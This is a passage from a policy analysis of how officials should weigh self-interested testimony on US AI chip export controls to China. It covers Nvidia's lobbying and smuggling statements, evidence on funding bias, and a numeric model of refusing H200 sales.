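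Advocates, however, have a reason to hide whatever hurts their side. The arrangement also depends on the official controlling their pay. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, note that Dewatripont and Tirole let the decision-maker commit to payments that depend on the outcome. Clients, not Congress, pay lobbyists, so the side with more money collects more evidence, and a side without an organised client may collect none.

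Yudkowsky thinks that two opposed advocates are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, but that many real problems have more sides. Chip controls affect Nvidia, the makers of chipmaking equipment, American AI developers who want more chips, the armed forces and allied governments. A hearing with one witness for the controls and one against would leave out most of these groups.

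### Rules for an official

1. Ask for the facts the speaker left out. A company that names three lost contracts should also list every bid it made in those years, including those it won and those it lost for other reasons. A trade association that publishes a survey should supply the questions, the number of companies it approached and the answers it didn't print.
2. Choose the sample before seeing the results. If the official picks the years, products and countries, the company cannot start its comparison in a boom.
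3. Make claims provable where possible. An official can ask to see contracts in confidence, or take testimony under oath so that lying has a price.
4. Treat a refusal as bad news for the speaker's case, but only when the speaker clearly has the facts and could share them safely.
5. Compare what the speaker tells different audiences. Executives have reason to sound worried in front of lawmakers and confident in front of investors, and securities law punishes them for misleading investors. A danger that a company mentions only to lawmakers deserves less weight.
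6. Find out who would lose if the claim were wrong, and whether anyone speaks for them. If nobody does, the official can pay an independent analyst to argue their case.
7. Keep a record of forecasts. *A Theory of Advocates* describes how a planner who deals repeatedly with the same advocate learns how accurate the advice is, which reduces the temptation to distort it. This works only if someone checks old forecasts, and officials often change jobs before the date arrives.

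An official may also have to choose between a neutral adviser who knows little and a biased one who knows a lot. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) analyses this trade-off for political leaders. For AI chips, a government analyst may have no commercial interest but only rough estimates of Huawei's output, while Nvidia's sales staff hear from Chinese customers every week. The official can rely on Nvidia for facts that others can confirm, such as prices and delivery times, and on the analyst for the forecast.

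Statements against interest need checking too, because the speaker may have another interest that the listener has missed. An official who admits that a control is leaking may want a larger enforcement budget. A large AI company that supports a costly safety rule may expect it to hurt smaller competitors more. In such cases the chance of hearing the statement when it is false is well above 5%. If it were 20%, and the chance of hearing it when true were still 30%, the official in the earlier example would raise their estimate from 40% to only 50%.

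## Who says it, what they gain, and how their claims turned out

In the debate over chip controls, almost every witness has a stake.

| Party | What tighter controls would bring | What they would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD | Little | Sales in China |
| Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers | Customers who cannot buy Nvidia's best chips | Foreign memory and tools, if the controls cover them |
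| The Chinese government | Faster growth of domestic chipmakers | Compute for its AI developers |
| American AI developers | Weaker Chinese competitors, more chips for themselves | Little |
| American cloud companies | Chips that would have gone to China | Chinese customers who rent abroad |
| American toolmakers | Equal terms, if the rules also bind Dutch and Japanese rivals | A large part of their sales |
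| The US Treasury | Nothing | Its 25% of H200 sales |

Chinese chipmakers' accounts already show some of the gain. Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than forty times what it was a year earlier, though it started from almost nothing and the AI boom would have helped it anyway. American toolmakers have the most to lose relative to their size. In their 2024 fiscal years, Lam Research made 42% of its sales in China and Applied Materials made 37%.

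Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, is among the most outspoken supporters of controls. It competes with Chinese developers, and it wanted to keep chips in the United States to secure its own supply and limit competition, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for controls on national security grounds, and the company could have both motives. Its investors include Amazon and Google, which make their own AI chips, and Nvidia, which agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion.

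Cloud companies support some restrictions and oppose others. Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have favoured American buyers like itself. Oracle, which was building data centres abroad, opposed the Biden administration's January 2025 plan to limit chip sales to most of the world, warning that it would give Chinese suppliers most of the global market. The Trump administration dropped the plan that May, before companies had to comply, so nobody can test the warning.

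The US government also has a financial stake. If it took 25% of the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October 2026, it received $600 million. Warren told the December hearing that President Trump apparently still owned tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock, and that the family of Howard Lutnick, whose department grants the licences, held some too (Decoding Fox News, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee*, 2026). Huang resigned in November 2026 and returned within two weeks, after Trump intervened. Trump has acknowledged that he did so partly because the stock market was falling (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

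### Who pays for the research

The Semiconductor Industry Association paid for BCG's 2020 forecast, and ITIF's model starts from the association's sales figures. ITIF receives money from technology companies. CSIS receives money from companies and governments, but its papers reach different conclusions. *Collateral Damage* stresses the harm that controls do to American industry, while *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found little harm. CSIS's funders therefore don't seem to dictate a single position, though they may influence which subjects it studies.

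Researchers whose work supports the controls have funders too. Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress have both received grants from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, though he has since moved that stake into a non-profit vehicle. McGuire's reputation depends partly on the controls' success, because he served on the National Security Council staff under Biden when Washington was writing them.

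These ties matter most where readers can't check the work, for instance when a researcher decides how far to trust anonymous industry sources.

### Nvidia's lobbying

CBS News reported in December 2026 (*Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*) that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. Teter has long sat on the board of the Semiconductor Industry Association and helped direct its lobbying. Sources told CBS News that he spoke to government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day.

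The CBS total is hard to verify. *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that Nvidia's own lobbyists declared $4.97 million in spending for 2025, and that the public filings do not show where $3.7 million of that total came from. In August 2026 Nvidia set up a political action committee, a fund for donations to candidates, according to *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying* (Lee, 2026). A month later Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Huang himself gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom.

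Even the larger figure is tiny compared with the potential profit. Huang says access to China is worth $50 billion a year in sales. If half of that is profit, spending $10.5 million would pay off by raising the chance of a single year's access by 1 in 2,400. A company would spend that much whether its arguments were good or bad, so the spending is not evidence against them. But when Nvidia and its trade association give lawmakers the same warning, it comes partly from the same person.

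### From "tall tales" to an admission

Nvidia's statements on smuggling are the best-documented test of its candour. In May 2025 Anthropic, arguing for stricter controls, cited two cases. Hong Kong customs officers had arrested two people with 70 graphics cards packed alongside live lobsters, and a woman had tried to enter China with 202 processors under a fake pregnant belly. Nvidia replied that American firms should not "tell tall tales", although, as TechSpot notes, customs authorities had published photographs and documents. Anthropic's examples were true but weak evidence, because the processors in the second case were Intel's and neither case involved the large servers that train AI models. The same month, Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence that any AI chips had been diverted.

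Also that month, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, the Singapore company that officials suspect of supplying China. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Gioino (2026), in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, reports both dates. Huang has since explained that the company did not seem to want Nvidia's staff to look in all the boxes at its data centres. So by June 2025 Nvidia had a private reason to doubt at least one large customer.

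His account then changed three times in three days:

1. On 1 December 2026, in a prepared statement to two House committees, he denied, "to the best of my knowledge", that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China.
2. Later that day, under oath, he agreed that some Nvidia chips had reached China, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee.
3. For the Senate on 3 December he wrote only that "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China". Asked about smuggling in general, he answered, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

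Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, points out that Huang's Senate wording describes what he believed at the time, so a later finding of smuggling would not contradict it. Huang also dropped a sentence saying he believed Nvidia had complied with all export laws, though he repeated the claim when senators questioned him. He blamed the smuggling on a long supply chain, in which chips pass through computer makers and data-centre owners that Nvidia doesn't control.

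Warren called the earlier denials lies. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang disagreed, saying he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips. "I made statements that were truthful," he said (Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). PBS News reported in *Fact-checking Jensen Huang's Senate testimony against his past comments* (2026) that several of his answers appeared to contradict his earlier statements. Even if he was sincere, his denials are weak evidence, since a seller has little reason to look hard for smuggling that raises its sales.

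Officials learned little about smuggling from the admission, because prosecutors in several countries had already brought cases. They learned more about Nvidia's denials, which the company seems to have made whether or not it had reason to doubt the smuggling reports. The admission does not show that Huang is wrong about Huawei. He had a motive to play down smuggled chips because they bring Nvidia revenue, but that motive has no bearing on whether Chinese customers will stay with Huawei. His figure of zero for Nvidia's Chinese market share probably leaves out smuggled chips too.

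### What Nvidia told different audiences

In his House statement, Huang warned about Huawei's protected home market and about repeating the 5G mistake. Hanson compares it with the statement Huang gave the Senate two days later, after lawmakers had questioned him for about 12 hours. Huang left both warnings out of the Senate statement but still argued for building the world's AI on American technology. He most likely omitted them because they would have sounded self-serving that week, so the omission is no evidence that he had stopped believing them.

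Nvidia's statements to customers are harder to reconcile with those warnings. At a Stanford event in March 2024, Huang said Nvidia's chips were so much cheaper to operate that a competitor's would not be cheap enough even if they were free. If that were true of Huawei's chips, Chinese companies would drop them as soon as they could buy Nvidia's again, and Nvidia would not suffer the lasting loss he warns Congress about. Both claims serve Nvidia's interests, one in sales and the other in lobbying, so the truth probably lies between them.

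Nvidia's third argument to the officials who grant export licences was that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. Supporters of selling to China also argue that dependence on American chips would give Washington leverage. Both can be true if Chinese companies come to depend on Nvidia and the armed forces do not, but then the leverage would not extend to the armed forces, the part of China that most worries Congress.

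The company has also been more forthcoming in private. While the industry was opposing Representative Bill Foster's Chip Security Act, the company told him that the chip tracking the bill would require was technically doable, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised by Newsroom America.

The most exact figures come from Nvidia's reports to investors. In its accounts for the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips it could no longer sell to China, and said that the new licence requirement had stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion of them. Securities law punishes false accounts, so these figures are much better evidence of the loss than a round number in a speech. In the same filings, Nvidia warns that export controls have harmed its competitive position and could harm it further. That warning is weaker evidence, although the same law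 covers it, because companies list almost every risk to make themselves harder to sue if one occurs.

### DeepSeek and Huawei

In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, told the Chinese news site 36Kr that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. American supporters of the controls often quote the remark because it suggests that the controls work and comes from someone who would like them to end. A Chinese developer who wanted Washington to drop the controls would have more reason to say that they made no difference.

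The remark partly serves his interest, however. Scarcity makes DeepSeek's results look more impressive, and CSIS points out that DeepSeek would have a reason to say it was short of chips if it had bought banned ones. CSIS cites a claim by SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had at least 10,000 H100s, which were never legal to sell in China, but it also thinks that DeepSeek's methods fit the slower H800s the company says it used. On balance, Liang's remark is still good evidence of a shortage, because DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Ascend chips also suggests one.

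Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, which sells chips, has given a different account. In February 2025 he told President Xi Jinping that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about American controls. He said he was leading more than 2,000 companies that would make China more than 70% self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028, CSIS reports. That June he told the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that the United States exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that its best single chip was still a generation behind. Expressing confidence to Xi could win him state support, and being modest about Huawei's chips in a newspaper that Washington reads could make further controls seem unnecessary.

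### How the claims have turned out

| Claim | Speaker's stake | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, May 2025: stories of smuggled chips are "tall tales" | Sells the chips | Huang conceded smuggling in December 2026 |
| Kessler, June 2025: Huawei can make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025 | Runs the controls | Epoch AI estimates 800,000 |
| McGuire, December 2025: Huawei will make 1 million in 2026 | Worked in the White House that wrote the controls | Epoch AI expects 1.5 million |
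| Ren, February 2025: China over 70% self-sufficient in 2028 | Sells the substitutes | Not yet due |

All three claims we can check so far were wrong in the direction that suited the speaker. Kessler, the head of BIS, was talking about production capacity, and Huawei could also use silicon TSMC had made for it earlier, which may explain part of his error. McGuire's figure was his middle case, and his estimates of total compute were closer. Three claims are too few to measure anyone's bias, and people remember statements that turned out badly. But it matters that officials underestimated Huawei, because a debate that checked only Nvidia's record would miss that error.

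### Measured bias in other fields

Researchers have compared forecasts with outcomes more systematically for ordinary regulation. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the forecast costs of 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety, with the costs that later studies found. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. Government agencies made most of the forecasts, so forecasts can be too high without a commercial motive. One cause was that companies found unexpectedly cheap ways to comply.

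Another cause was that the rules often achieved less than expected, for instance when some companies did not comply. For the two main agencies' rules, forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution or risk removed were too low about as often as too high. So a forecast can overstate both the total cost and the benefits. The study covers compliance costs, not lost market share, for which nobody has a comparable set of cases. BCG's forecast missed in the direction one would expect from industry, and nobody can check the encryption forecasts.

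Medical research provides a better measure of how funding affects findings. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence. The papers compared drug and medical device studies funded by the manufacturer with studies that were not. Manufacturer-funded studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to draw favourable conclusions. If half of the independent studies reported favourable results, about 64% of the funded ones would.

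The funded studies did no worse on the usual quality checks, and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. The bias must therefore come partly from choices those checks miss, such as which rival treatment to test against and which results to publish. A funded study of chip controls is likewise still evidence, but the reader should look first at what it compares. ITIF, for example, chose to model a ban on every American chip.

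Money can also reach the public debate through charities. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched donations by large American companies' foundations with comments that charities and companies sent to federal agencies about proposed rules between 2003 and 2016. Shortly after a company gave to a charity, the charity became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments resembled the company's more closely than other charities' did. When a company's recent grantees also commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was more similar to the company's comments.

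Companies may give to charities that already agree with them, and the researchers could not observe anyone changing their mind. Even so, an official who treats a charity the company funds as an independent voice is counting one interest twice. Officials should ask everyone who testifies on chip controls, on either side, who has paid them in recent years.

Disclosure alone may not help. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to guess the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jar closely, advised them.

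| How the experiment paid the adviser | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| For an accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For a high guess, with the guesser unaware | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| For a high guess, with the guesser informed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

When the guessers knew about the conflict, advisers raised their figures by another $4, and the guesses rose by $1.33. Guessers did discount the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than when they were not told. The experimenters suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once guessers had been warned, and also exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. The stakes were small and the students could not check the advice. An official who can demand the underlying data is in a better position, so disclosure is more useful as a reason to ask for evidence than as a substitute for it.

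### What a policymaker can do

Statements that carry a legal penalty for lying deserve more weight only when they concern facts. The oath led Huang to make an admission about smuggling, but an oath cannot make a forecast for 2030 more accurate, and a statement of past belief is almost impossible to disprove. Even on factual questions, Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much revenue they brought, or why the sales had stopped, according to the House committee's Republicans, whom Gioino quotes. Nvidia has those answers in its records, so a written demand to the company, with a deadline and a penalty for false answers, would get more than another day of questioning Huang. The committee could put similar questions to Lutnick, who is due to testify on 17 December, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*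 (2026).

It also helps to ask companies technical questions before writing a rule. In 2022 officials did not realise that Nvidia could slow the connections on its finished A100 chips by blowing tiny fuses in them, which brought the chips under the new limit almost immediately. CSIS reports that officials had expected a redesign to take years. Nvidia had no reason to volunteer the information, and its sales to China over the following year exceeded $9 billion. Officials might have avoided the mistake if they had asked Nvidia whether it could modify existing chips and required a written answer. Refusing to talk to the company because it had an interest in the rule would not have prevented it.

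Forecasts should have a date, a number and a condition. "We will lose China" can't be proved wrong because it doesn't say by when or compared with what. Before Congress votes on the AI OVERWATCH Act, a committee could ask Nvidia, BIS and Anthropic each to estimate how many H100-equivalents Huawei will ship in 2028, and what share of Chinese developers' compute will run on American chips, both if the bill passes and if it does not. Only the estimates for the outcome that occurs could be checked, but they would show who had been closer. The difference between each organization's two sets of estimates would also show how much effect it expects the bill to have. The committee should publish the estimates and review them after 2028.

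The committee also needs an estimate from someone with no stake in the answer. The Commerce Department is a poor choice because it runs the controls and the federal government takes a share of the H200 sales. Better candidates are GAO, which reports to Congress and has studied export controls before, and Federal Reserve economists, who produced some of the best evidence on American suppliers' losses. Independent analysts also need data, as the National Academies panel found in 1987 when it asked for the Pentagon's figures. Congress should give them access to licence applications, customs records and companies' order books, under rules that protect trade secrets. It should also fix their fee and the publication date in advance, so that neither depends on what they find.

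## One decision worked through with numbers

Suppose Nvidia asks to sell Chinese companies 1 million H200s for delivery in 2027, slightly more than Khawam estimates the January 2026 rule allows. An official must grant or refuse the whole request. The steps of the ceding-markets argument become terms in one calculation. An H200 has the same processor as an H100 but more memory, so it counts as about one H100-equivalent.

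### The formula

AI chips typically last only a few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary. If the H200s would run for five years, from 2027 to 2031, then refusing them denies China this much compute in year *t*:

*D*(*t*) = *W* × (1 − *b*(*t*))

*W* is the number of chips withheld and *b*(*t*) is the backfill by year *t*. The unit is the chip-year, the use of one H200 for one year. If buyers have replaced 30% of the million chips by 2028, the refusal denies them 700,000 chip-years in 2028.

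Some of the replacements will come from factories that Huawei and its suppliers build only because of the refusal. Backfill already includes those chips while the H200s would have been running, so subtracting them again would count them twice. But the draft treaty also notes that factories go on producing chips for many years. After 2031 the H200s would be gone anyway, and the extra chips from those factories leave China with more compute than if Washington had said yes:

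*D*(*t*) = −*W* × *g*

where *g* is the number of extra chips running, as a share of *W*.

The American side bears a cost:

*C* = *π* × *W* × (1 − *r* + *p*)

The profit on each chip is *π*, including the Treasury's share of the proceeds. The share of the chips that Nvidia could sell to someone else is *r*. The refusal has a chance *p* of also losing Nvidia the buyers' next order, which would have replaced their H200s in 2032. For simplicity, that order has the same size and profit as the first, and Nvidia would have no other buyer for it.

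### Three cases

The low case is the one where refusing works worst. Backfill rises in equal steps between the two years given, and profit is $15,000 per chip throughout.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backfill in 2027 | 40% | 15% | 5% |
| Backfill in 2031 | 100% | 75% | 45% |
| Extra rival chips after 2031 (*g*) | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Chips Nvidia could sell elsewhere (*r*) | 20% | 70% | 90% |
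| Chance of losing the next order (*p*) | 50% | 20% | 5% |

All of these inputs are illustrative, though some have more support than others. The middle backfill path fits Chinese factories' small contribution in 2026 and Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030. Nvidia's forecast of record sales without China supports a high *r*. *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, a Heritage Foundation commentary by Smith and Burack (2025), quotes Huang as saying that "everything is sold out", though Nvidia later tried to retract the statement. The profit per chip, *g* and *p* are guesses.

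| Result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million chip-years denied, 2027–29 | 1.35 | 2.10 | 2.55 |
| Million chip-years denied, 2027–31 | 1.50 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| Million chip-years denied, 2027–36 | −1.00 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Cost to the American side | $19.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $2.25 billion |
| Cost per chip-year denied, 2027–29 | $14,400 | $3,600 | $900 |

In the middle case, an official who cares about the first three years should refuse if keeping one H200 from Chinese developers for a year is worth more than $3,600 to the United States. Nobody has measured that value, but the price of adding American compute gives a rough comparison. At Epoch's price of $40,000 for a B300, which does the work of about 2.5 H100s, a year's use of one H100-equivalent costs about $3,200, before electricity and buildings. If the goal is to preserve the ratio of American to Chinese compute, and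 Americans have six times as much, they must add six chips to offset each one sold to China. That costs about $19,000 a year, so refusing is the cheaper way to protect the ratio from 2027 to 2029, even in the low case.

In the low case, though, refusing to sell the chips leaves China with more compute over the full ten years than selling them would. Someone who gives every year equal weight should then approve the sale, whatever a chip-year is worth.

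These results also assume that Beijing would let the chips in, which it mostly did not in 2026. If it admitted only 200,000 of the million, the compute denied and the lost profit would both be a fifth as large. The cost per chip-year would stay the same, but the decision would matter much less to either side.

### Which input matters most

The next table gives the range of the cost per chip-year denied when one input at a time moves from its middle value to its low and high values. The cost is $3,600 over three years and $3,300 over ten when every input has its middle value.

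| Input changed | Cost per chip-year, 2027–29 | Cost per chip-year, 2027–36 |
|---|---|---|
| Backfill | $2,900–5,600 | $2,300–7,500 |
| Extra rival chips after 2031 | No change | $2,700–30,000 |
| Chips Nvidia could sell elsewhere | $2,100–7,100 | $2,000–6,700 |
| Chance of losing the next order | $2,500–5,700 | $2,300–5,300 |

Over three years, the most important input is whether Nvidia has other buyers, which an official can check by asking to see its orders. Over ten years, the most important input is how much the refusal strengthens the rival, which is also the input with the least evidence.

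A small amount of extra growth would reverse the result. In the middle case, the refusal denies China nothing on balance over ten years if *g* is 55%, which means 550,000 extra chips running in each year after 2031. If chips last five years, Chinese factories would have to make about 110,000 more a year. That is less than 1% of the 12 million H100-equivalents that Huawei might make in 2030 in Epoch's optimistic scenario. This is the strongest point in favor of Huang's argument, because no study of export controls could detect a 1% change in Huawei's output.

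Theory does not settle whether *g* is positive. In the model of Atalar (2026), suppliers compete with foreign firms for domestic buyers. Weak suppliers have little chance of winning those buyers and strong ones already have them, so suppliers in the middle invest most in innovation. Huawei is probably in the middle, since it sells all it can make but its best chips trail Nvidia's, which suggests that *g* is higher than 10%. But in the model of Ma, Wang and Zhu's *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, knowledge travels with trade, so American controls sharply reduce what China learns from abroad, and technical progress slows in both countries. That would make *g* negative. This effect is probably stronger for chipmaking machines than for H200s, because an engineer learns little about how to make a chip from owning a finished one.

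### When the compute matters

Much of the disagreement over export controls is about when transformative AI will arrive. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from an American law and economics think tank, ties the controls' value to whether it arrives within two to three years or takes a decade or more. Smith and Burack defend the controls on the assumption that it will arrive within two to three years. They say the controls were meant only to prolong the American lead during a critical period, not to be fully effective forever.

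The three cases show how confident in an early date an official must be. Suppose the decisive moment comes either in 2027–29, with probability *q*, or in 2032–36. In the low case, the refusal denies China an average of 450,000 chips in the early years but gives it 500,000 extra in the later ones. The expected effect at the decisive moment is

450,000 × *q* − 500,000 × (1 − *q*)

which is positive only if *q* is above 53%. In the middle case the averages are 700,000 denied and 100,000 extra, so *q* need only be above 12.5%. In the high case any probability will do.

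These thresholds are probably too high, because each chip matters less when there are more of them. Half a million H200s would be a large addition to Chinese compute in 2027 but perhaps a negligible one in 2035. The opposite would be true if the refusal raised Huawei's growth rate, so that its extra output grew along with the market. An official who expects a contest of several decades should therefore work harder to find out whether controls have a lasting effect on Chinese chipmakers' growth than to estimate their output next year.

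### What market share is for

The calculation treats lost sales as lost profit and gives no separate value to market share. Nvidia's shareholders may value market share for its own sake, but an official should value it only for any security it provides.

One benefit is revenue, which the cost *C* already includes. Nvidia has enough cash for research, so another $15 billion of profit would probably add little to American technology.

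Another is influence over standards, such as which software AI developers learn and which chips new tools support. Nvidia mostly wins or loses that influence country by country. Huawei can't compete seriously for it abroad while Chinese buyers purchase every chip it makes, so a shortage in China helps Nvidia's position elsewhere for now.

The third is the power to threaten to cut off supply. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, find that this power rises disproportionately as a country approaches control of the whole supply of an input. For example, in the constant-elasticity formula with an elasticity of 2, losing a supplier with a share *s* of a buyer's spending multiplies the buyer's cost of compute by 1/(1 − *s*). The factor is 20 at Nvidia's old share of 95% in China, 1.7 at the 40% that Bernstein estimated for 2025, and 1.09 at the 8%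 it forecast for 2026. These figures are too precise for a real ban, but they show why a small share gives almost no leverage. A million H200s would not restore the old share, and Beijing has told Chinese industry since 2020 to end its reliance on foreign technology.

The leverage is greater in other countries. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chains, one firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators worldwide, which makes the factor about 7. But buyers who expect threats look for other suppliers, and the American government has given them reason to. It added 264 Chinese companies to the Entity List in 2024, up from about 10 a year in 2014–18, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*.

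Governments might also use American chips to enforce agreements on AI, if the chips could record or limit what they compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites estimates that such features need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread. H200s sold in 2027 would be out of use before then. Ansari also warns that chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated long enough for the plan to work.

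### Formal models of the best level of control

Economists have tried to work out how strict a control should be, and their answers depend heavily on what they assume the government wants.

*Sabotage as Industrial Policy* (Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman, 2024) examines whether a country can raise its own income by making foreign chip factories less productive. A little sabotage makes Americans poorer, because foreigners still make the chips and charge more for them. Enough sabotage can make Americans richer, because production moves to the United States and raises American wages relative to foreign ones. In the paper's data, Americans import 57% of the chips they use. With a trade elasticity of 2, the paper's formula implies Americans lose until that share falls to about 17%. Ending imports altogether would raise US real income by about 0.2%, or by about 0.02% if the elasticity is 4.

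This supports broad restrictions but has little bearing on the H200 decision. The "foreign" producers in the model are the rest of the world, including Taiwan, which makes Nvidia's chips. China has only about 22% of the world chip market. The economists also assume that sabotage costs nothing and that nobody retaliates. They leave out learning by doing, which could strengthen the case for sabotage.

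Controls can also be worthwhile without raising income. Crosignani and colleagues cite Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, who argue that export controls may be the best policy for a dominant country even if they destroy some of its own firms' value, provided its government values influence over other countries enough to accept that loss. In the 2026 version of their paper, the three economists add that such a country can gain by committing to limit its threats, because others then stay in its network. Other countries have to believe that commitment, which is hard to achieve when Washington bans a chip in April and allows it again by July.

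Lam and Santacreu (2025), in *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, state the government's goal explicitly. A government that cares only about Americans' consumption has no reason to impose controls, but if it also values a technological lead, controls can be worthwhile. When stricter controls make Chinese retaliation more likely, the best policy is somewhere between free trade and a complete ban. The H200 calculation can't produce an intermediate answer because its costs and benefits both grow in proportion to *W*, so the best choice is always all or nothing. An official worried about losing rare earths might approve part of the request, which is close to the sliding scale the Asia Society describes as one option for chips like the H20 and H200.

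Park (2021) shows in *A Model of the Chip War* how a control can backfire. When a government cuts off an essential input, less productive firms enter the market to supply it. Unless almost all the existing and new suppliers cooperate with the government, the control fails, foreign firms gain and domestic firms lose. The result depends on newcomers being able to make the input. That is plausible for pipelayers or armed drones, but much less so for advanced chips, as long as allied governments also restrict the machines for making them.

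### The same calculation for a safety test

A rule that every AI model must pass safety tests before release withholds a product for a time, and its purpose is to prevent harm. The first formula becomes

risk avoided = risk that the tests would remove × (1 − *b*)

where *b* is now the share of use that moves to untested foreign models.

Suppose a developer earns a profit of $500 million a month at home and the same abroad. A new model would add $100 million a month in total, but a rule requires two months of tests before release, so the delay costs $200 million. The rule covers everyone who sells in the home market, but foreign rivals can sell untested models elsewhere, and 10% of the developer's foreign customers move to them. The developer loses $50 million a month from these customers, or $100 million during the tests. If a quarter of them stay away for two more years, it loses another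 $300 million, for a total of $600 million.

About 5% of all use has moved to untested models. If a serious accident would cost $60 billion, the rule pays for itself when the tests cut the chance of one by about 1.1 percentage points. If the rule covered only models developed at home, customers in the home market could switch to foreign models too. The cost would rise to $1 billion, and the tests would have to cut the chance by about 1.9 points.

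For chips, the ten-year result depended mostly on how much the refusal would strengthen Huawei. Here, two months of extra sales would do little for a foreign AI developer, so the result depends mostly on whether the rule also binds foreign companies, which lawmakers can decide.

In June 2026 an export control shut off Anthropic's leading models worldwide for under three weeks, according to the legal news site Lawfare. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) recounts that international access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards, while the company released a more specialised one mainly to approved American institutions. The shutdown was harsher than a testing rule, which would leave existing models on sale. The share of foreign customers who left during those weeks and had not returned by the autumn would therefore be a cautious upper estimate of the share that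 a short testing delay would lose.
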